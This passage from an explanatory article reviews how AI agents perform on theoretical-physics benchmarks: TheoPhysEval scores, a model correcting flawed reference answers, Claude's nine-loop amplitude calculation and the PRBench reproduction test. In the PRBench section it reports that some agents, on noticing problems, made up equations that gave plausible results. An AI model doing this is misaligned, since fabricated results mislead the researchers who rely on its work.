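| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50, the 98% reported in the press, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Because this was a single run of 50 problems, its long-run success rate on similar problems could plausibly be as low as 89%. Its three-problem lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could be luck.

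The one problem that Astra missed with web search gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. No other agent solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involves some play on the terms in the question. Without web search, Astra failed three more and wrongly rejected two of those as impossible. (GPT-5.6-Sol had been right to reject the question about the electron's time of flight, so a refusal can be either a good sign or a bad one.)

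The weaker agents made mistakes that an expert would notice. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM copied the five-dimensional formulas into the four-dimensional universe. GPT-5.6-Sol had made the same kind of mistake in the Yale evaluation by using results where they didn't apply.

Chandra and colleagues think their problems are on average more advanced than CritPt's, yet AI models score far higher on them. They suspect that inaccurate marking in other benchmarks is part of the explanation, which fits the Yale team's findings. They also didn't select problems for being hard for AI, whereas Humanity's Last Exam did, so scores on the two would differ even with perfect marking.

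### When the model disputed the answers

According to Kagan-Kans, Raju told a colloquium in September that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. Once the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 90%. The team then showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the humans had made the mistakes. The contributors rechecked their work and found subtle errors. With those corrected, Astra's answers were right in every case but one.

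A rise from nearly 90% to 98% means that roughly five of the 50 reference answers had been wrong. Specialists had written these answers to problems they posed themselves, in their own subjects. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of them, now runs his old papers through Astra, one a day, and gets comments on nearly all of them.

Two more problems did not fully specify their conventions, the same fault that the Yale reviewers found in the Kitaev challenge. An automated analysis caught this only after the final runs, and the team decided to accept each convention the agents had used. If no problem had more than one of these faults, about seven of the 50 problems (14%) were faulty by the Yale team's standard.

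The team rechecked the reference answers that Astra had failed to match, so, as in the Yale audit, a wrong answer would have stayed in the key if the contributor and Astra had made the same mistake. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The corrections do have some independent support, however. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only three of the 49 problems that Astra solved, so if five answers changed after Astra's objections, Opus must have matched at least two of the new ones. A specific error in a derivation is also easier to confirm than a general complaint that a question is unclear, because the contributor can redo the step.

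As far as Chandra and colleagues know, nobody had published the answers when the tests took place, so the agents could hardly have memorized them from the literature. But the team says it cannot rule out that some answers leaked through the AI tools that contributors used.

The agents remembered the methods. Together they solved 177 problems with web search and 174 without it, even though many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from particular papers. For one problem, a human would need the background paper just to understand the notation. It is reasonable to test this knowledge, since physicists are expected to know the literature. A high score on TheoPhysEval therefore shows skill at adapting known methods to new cases. The collection has no important open problems because the team advised contributors to publish solutions to those instead.

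### Nine loops

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, challenged AI companies to solve one of the outstanding problems in his old field. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation. When a problem needs a new idea, nobody knows how hard the idea is to find until somebody finds it.

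The problem concerns a scattering amplitude, the quantity from which physicists work out how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They calculate it as a series of corrections,

$$A = A_0 + aA_1 + a^2A_2 + a^3A_3 + \dots,$$

where $a$ measures the strength of the force and $A_L$ is the correction with $L$ loops. The work grows exponentially with each loop, and most calculations stop at two or three. For six particles in planar $N=4$ super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory that physicists use to test new methods, a group around Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

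At the end of August, two physicists at Anthropic told von Hippel that Claude had reached nine loops. 张 (2026) describes how in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The physicists gave the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 a one-sentence description of the problem and afterwards asked only for a progress report every few hours. The calculation took several days.

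Claude used Dixon's own method, the bootstrap. Instead of adding up an enormous number of diagrams, the physicist writes down every function that the answer could be and uses physical requirements to eliminate candidates. A toy version starts with

$$f(x,y) = \alpha x^2 + \beta xy + \gamma y^2.$$

If swapping $x$ and $y$ must leave $f$ unchanged, then $\alpha=\gamma$. If $f$ must also vanish when $x=y$, then $\beta=-2\alpha$, which leaves $f=\alpha(x-y)^2$. One known value of $f$ at a point where $x$ and $y$ differ then fixes $\alpha$. The nine-loop answer has more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, compared with three here.

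Claude did the calculation by two separate routes, and all the coefficients agreed. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. Dixon then verified the result independently, and the files are public.

Anthropic paid von Hippel to write an account of the work for its website. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4gravitons, he says the rate was about the middle of what he earns from journalism. He signed nothing with Anthropic, not even a confidentiality agreement, and allowed the company to propose only light edits. He has not seen Claude's logs. None of this undermines the result, which Dixon checked and others can check too. The claim that Claude worked almost without supervision depends on Anthropic's word, although anyone with access to Fable 5.1 can try something similar.

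Von Hippel is measured about what Claude achieved. The problem had "a clear recipe", refined over several papers, and another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. He had wrongly expected the computation to be too expensive without a new technique. More than 90% of the computing cost went on running the language model, and the rest on the physics calculation.

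Physicists had wanted this new result, so it goes further than a benchmark question. But people had chosen the theory, the amplitude and the method. The bootstrap also provides the feedback that Hugging Face found missing in most theoretical physics, because a wrong step is likely to violate one of the requirements or make the two routes disagree.

### Reproducing published papers

A team at Peking University tested a different part of research with PRBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce the results of a physics paper based on computer modeling or numerical simulation. The paper provides the question and the physical model, but the agent has to write the code and make all the numerical choices that the paper leaves out.

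No agent reproduced the full numerical results of any paper within the required accuracy. The best was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3, with an overall score of 34%, which includes credit for understanding the paper and for the quality of the code. The agents could explain the papers' methods well, and then got the work wrong:

- In a nuclear physics task, the agent had to solve a set of equations in which the particles collectively determine the forces on each one. It solved for a single particle in a fixed potential instead, which is closer to a textbook exercise.
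- In a simulation of quarks, the agent switched to a more modern formulation and then misread a symbol from the original paper, mixing two incompatible sets of definitions.
- When a program ran without an error message, agents tended to assume that the result was right. Some that did notice a problem made up equations that gave plausible results.

GPT-5.3 is several releases older than GPT-5.6-Sol, and later models have done well on similar work. GPT-6 Astra correctly solved a TheoPhysEval problem that requires a three-dimensional simulation of a fluid flowing over a plate, with no instructions on how to set it up. Kagan-Kans mentions a Turkish physicist who reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Neither case is a rerun of PRBench, and people are more likely to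 post striking successes than failures. Still, the zero from PRBench probably no longer describes the best agents.

AI agents still do poorly on whole research projects. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, from December 2026, covers a test in which nine agents produced 135 papers. The assessors found integrity defects in 114, and none met all the criteria that scientists had set. Only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. The test bears on physics only indirectly, but it assessed finished research rather than single answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the same distinction within AI research, between tasks with easily verified results, where agents now make progress, and open-ended work, which requires them to backtrack and try unconventional approaches.

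### The 872 errors in astrophysics

The November 2026 announcement of 872 major errors in astrophysics is a reason not to conclude from TheoPhysEval that an AI system is right whenever it disagrees with a published paper.

The announcement mentioned some 150,000 indexed papers and 50,000 audited ones. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, points out that the audit of the 50,000 screened for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and machine-written text, and found very little. The 872 errors come from a closer examination of only 659 papers, 200 of them chosen because they were the most cited. That is an average of 1.3 major errors per paper, in papers that astronomers have been reading and using for years. Either the field is in a terrible state or the count uses too broad a definition of "error".

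Paul Torrey's defense of the galaxy-simulation paper, the first item on the list, supports the second explanation. He had little reason to favor the paper, since he co-authored one of the papers that criticize its claim to match observations. His verdicts show that 872 is a count of objections, some of which specialists reject, but they cover only a few papers that he knew, so they don't give an error rate for the whole list.

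In mathematics, by contrast, Castillo-Ramirez spent several months having AI check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him, as he describes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026). The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper that he had wondered about for some time.

The difference is probably in the kind of claim the AI was objecting to. A step in a proof is either valid or invalid, and the calculations in TheoPhysEval are much the same. Whether a simulation "matches" observations depends on the size of the uncertainties and the choice of calibration, and the AI had relied on a calibration that astronomers avoid. Castillo-Ramirez also checked each flag before announcing anything, and the same checking would have shortened the astrophysics list considerably.

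### Physicists' views

The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed all use AI or see colleagues using it, and they mostly agree about calculation. Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known living theorists, uses OpenAI's models for literature searches and calculations, and says that many physicists find AI useful for ones that "in the past were maybe too long". Karch has agents running almost around the clock. (OpenAI gives him an expensive subscription for free.)

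Raju thinks his kind of test has reached the end of its usefulness. His contributors sent the hardest well-defined problems they could, and he plans no second version. He told Kagan-Kans that researchers can still give models open problems, "but that's not an evaluation". An open problem has no known answer to mark against, and a model's failure may only mean that the problem is too hard for anyone. Ansari and colleagues are more hopeful about testing and call for a new style of benchmark built from hard, properly verified physics tasks.

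They disagree more about how long the rest of research will remain human work. Matthew Schwartz wrote in *Vibe physics* that theoretical physics depends on intuition and choosing the right approximations, and he picked a project for Claude with an established framework and a clear goal. But *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that in the same month he showed an audience a slide reading "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not".

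His later work gives some support to both statements. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suit it, using BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work toward questions that mattered in their fields.

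Chandra and colleagues have noticed the same weakness. When they ask agents for new problems, the agents dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. In the team's experience, current agents also seldom change direction as a good researcher would, by replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is still interesting. The team says that it cannot quantify these impressions, that other physicists may have had different experiences, and that the impressions are not a forecast.

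Kagan-Kans suggests that physicists may calculate less and spend more time on concepts, at least for a while. This would be awkward for students, who traditionally learn the concepts by calculating. Until recently, some of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems would have made good first research projects, each with an original result. Because an agent can produce the answer to such a problem for less than $3, Chandra and colleagues now advise supervisors against assigning them to beginners unless everyone understands that the point is to work through them.
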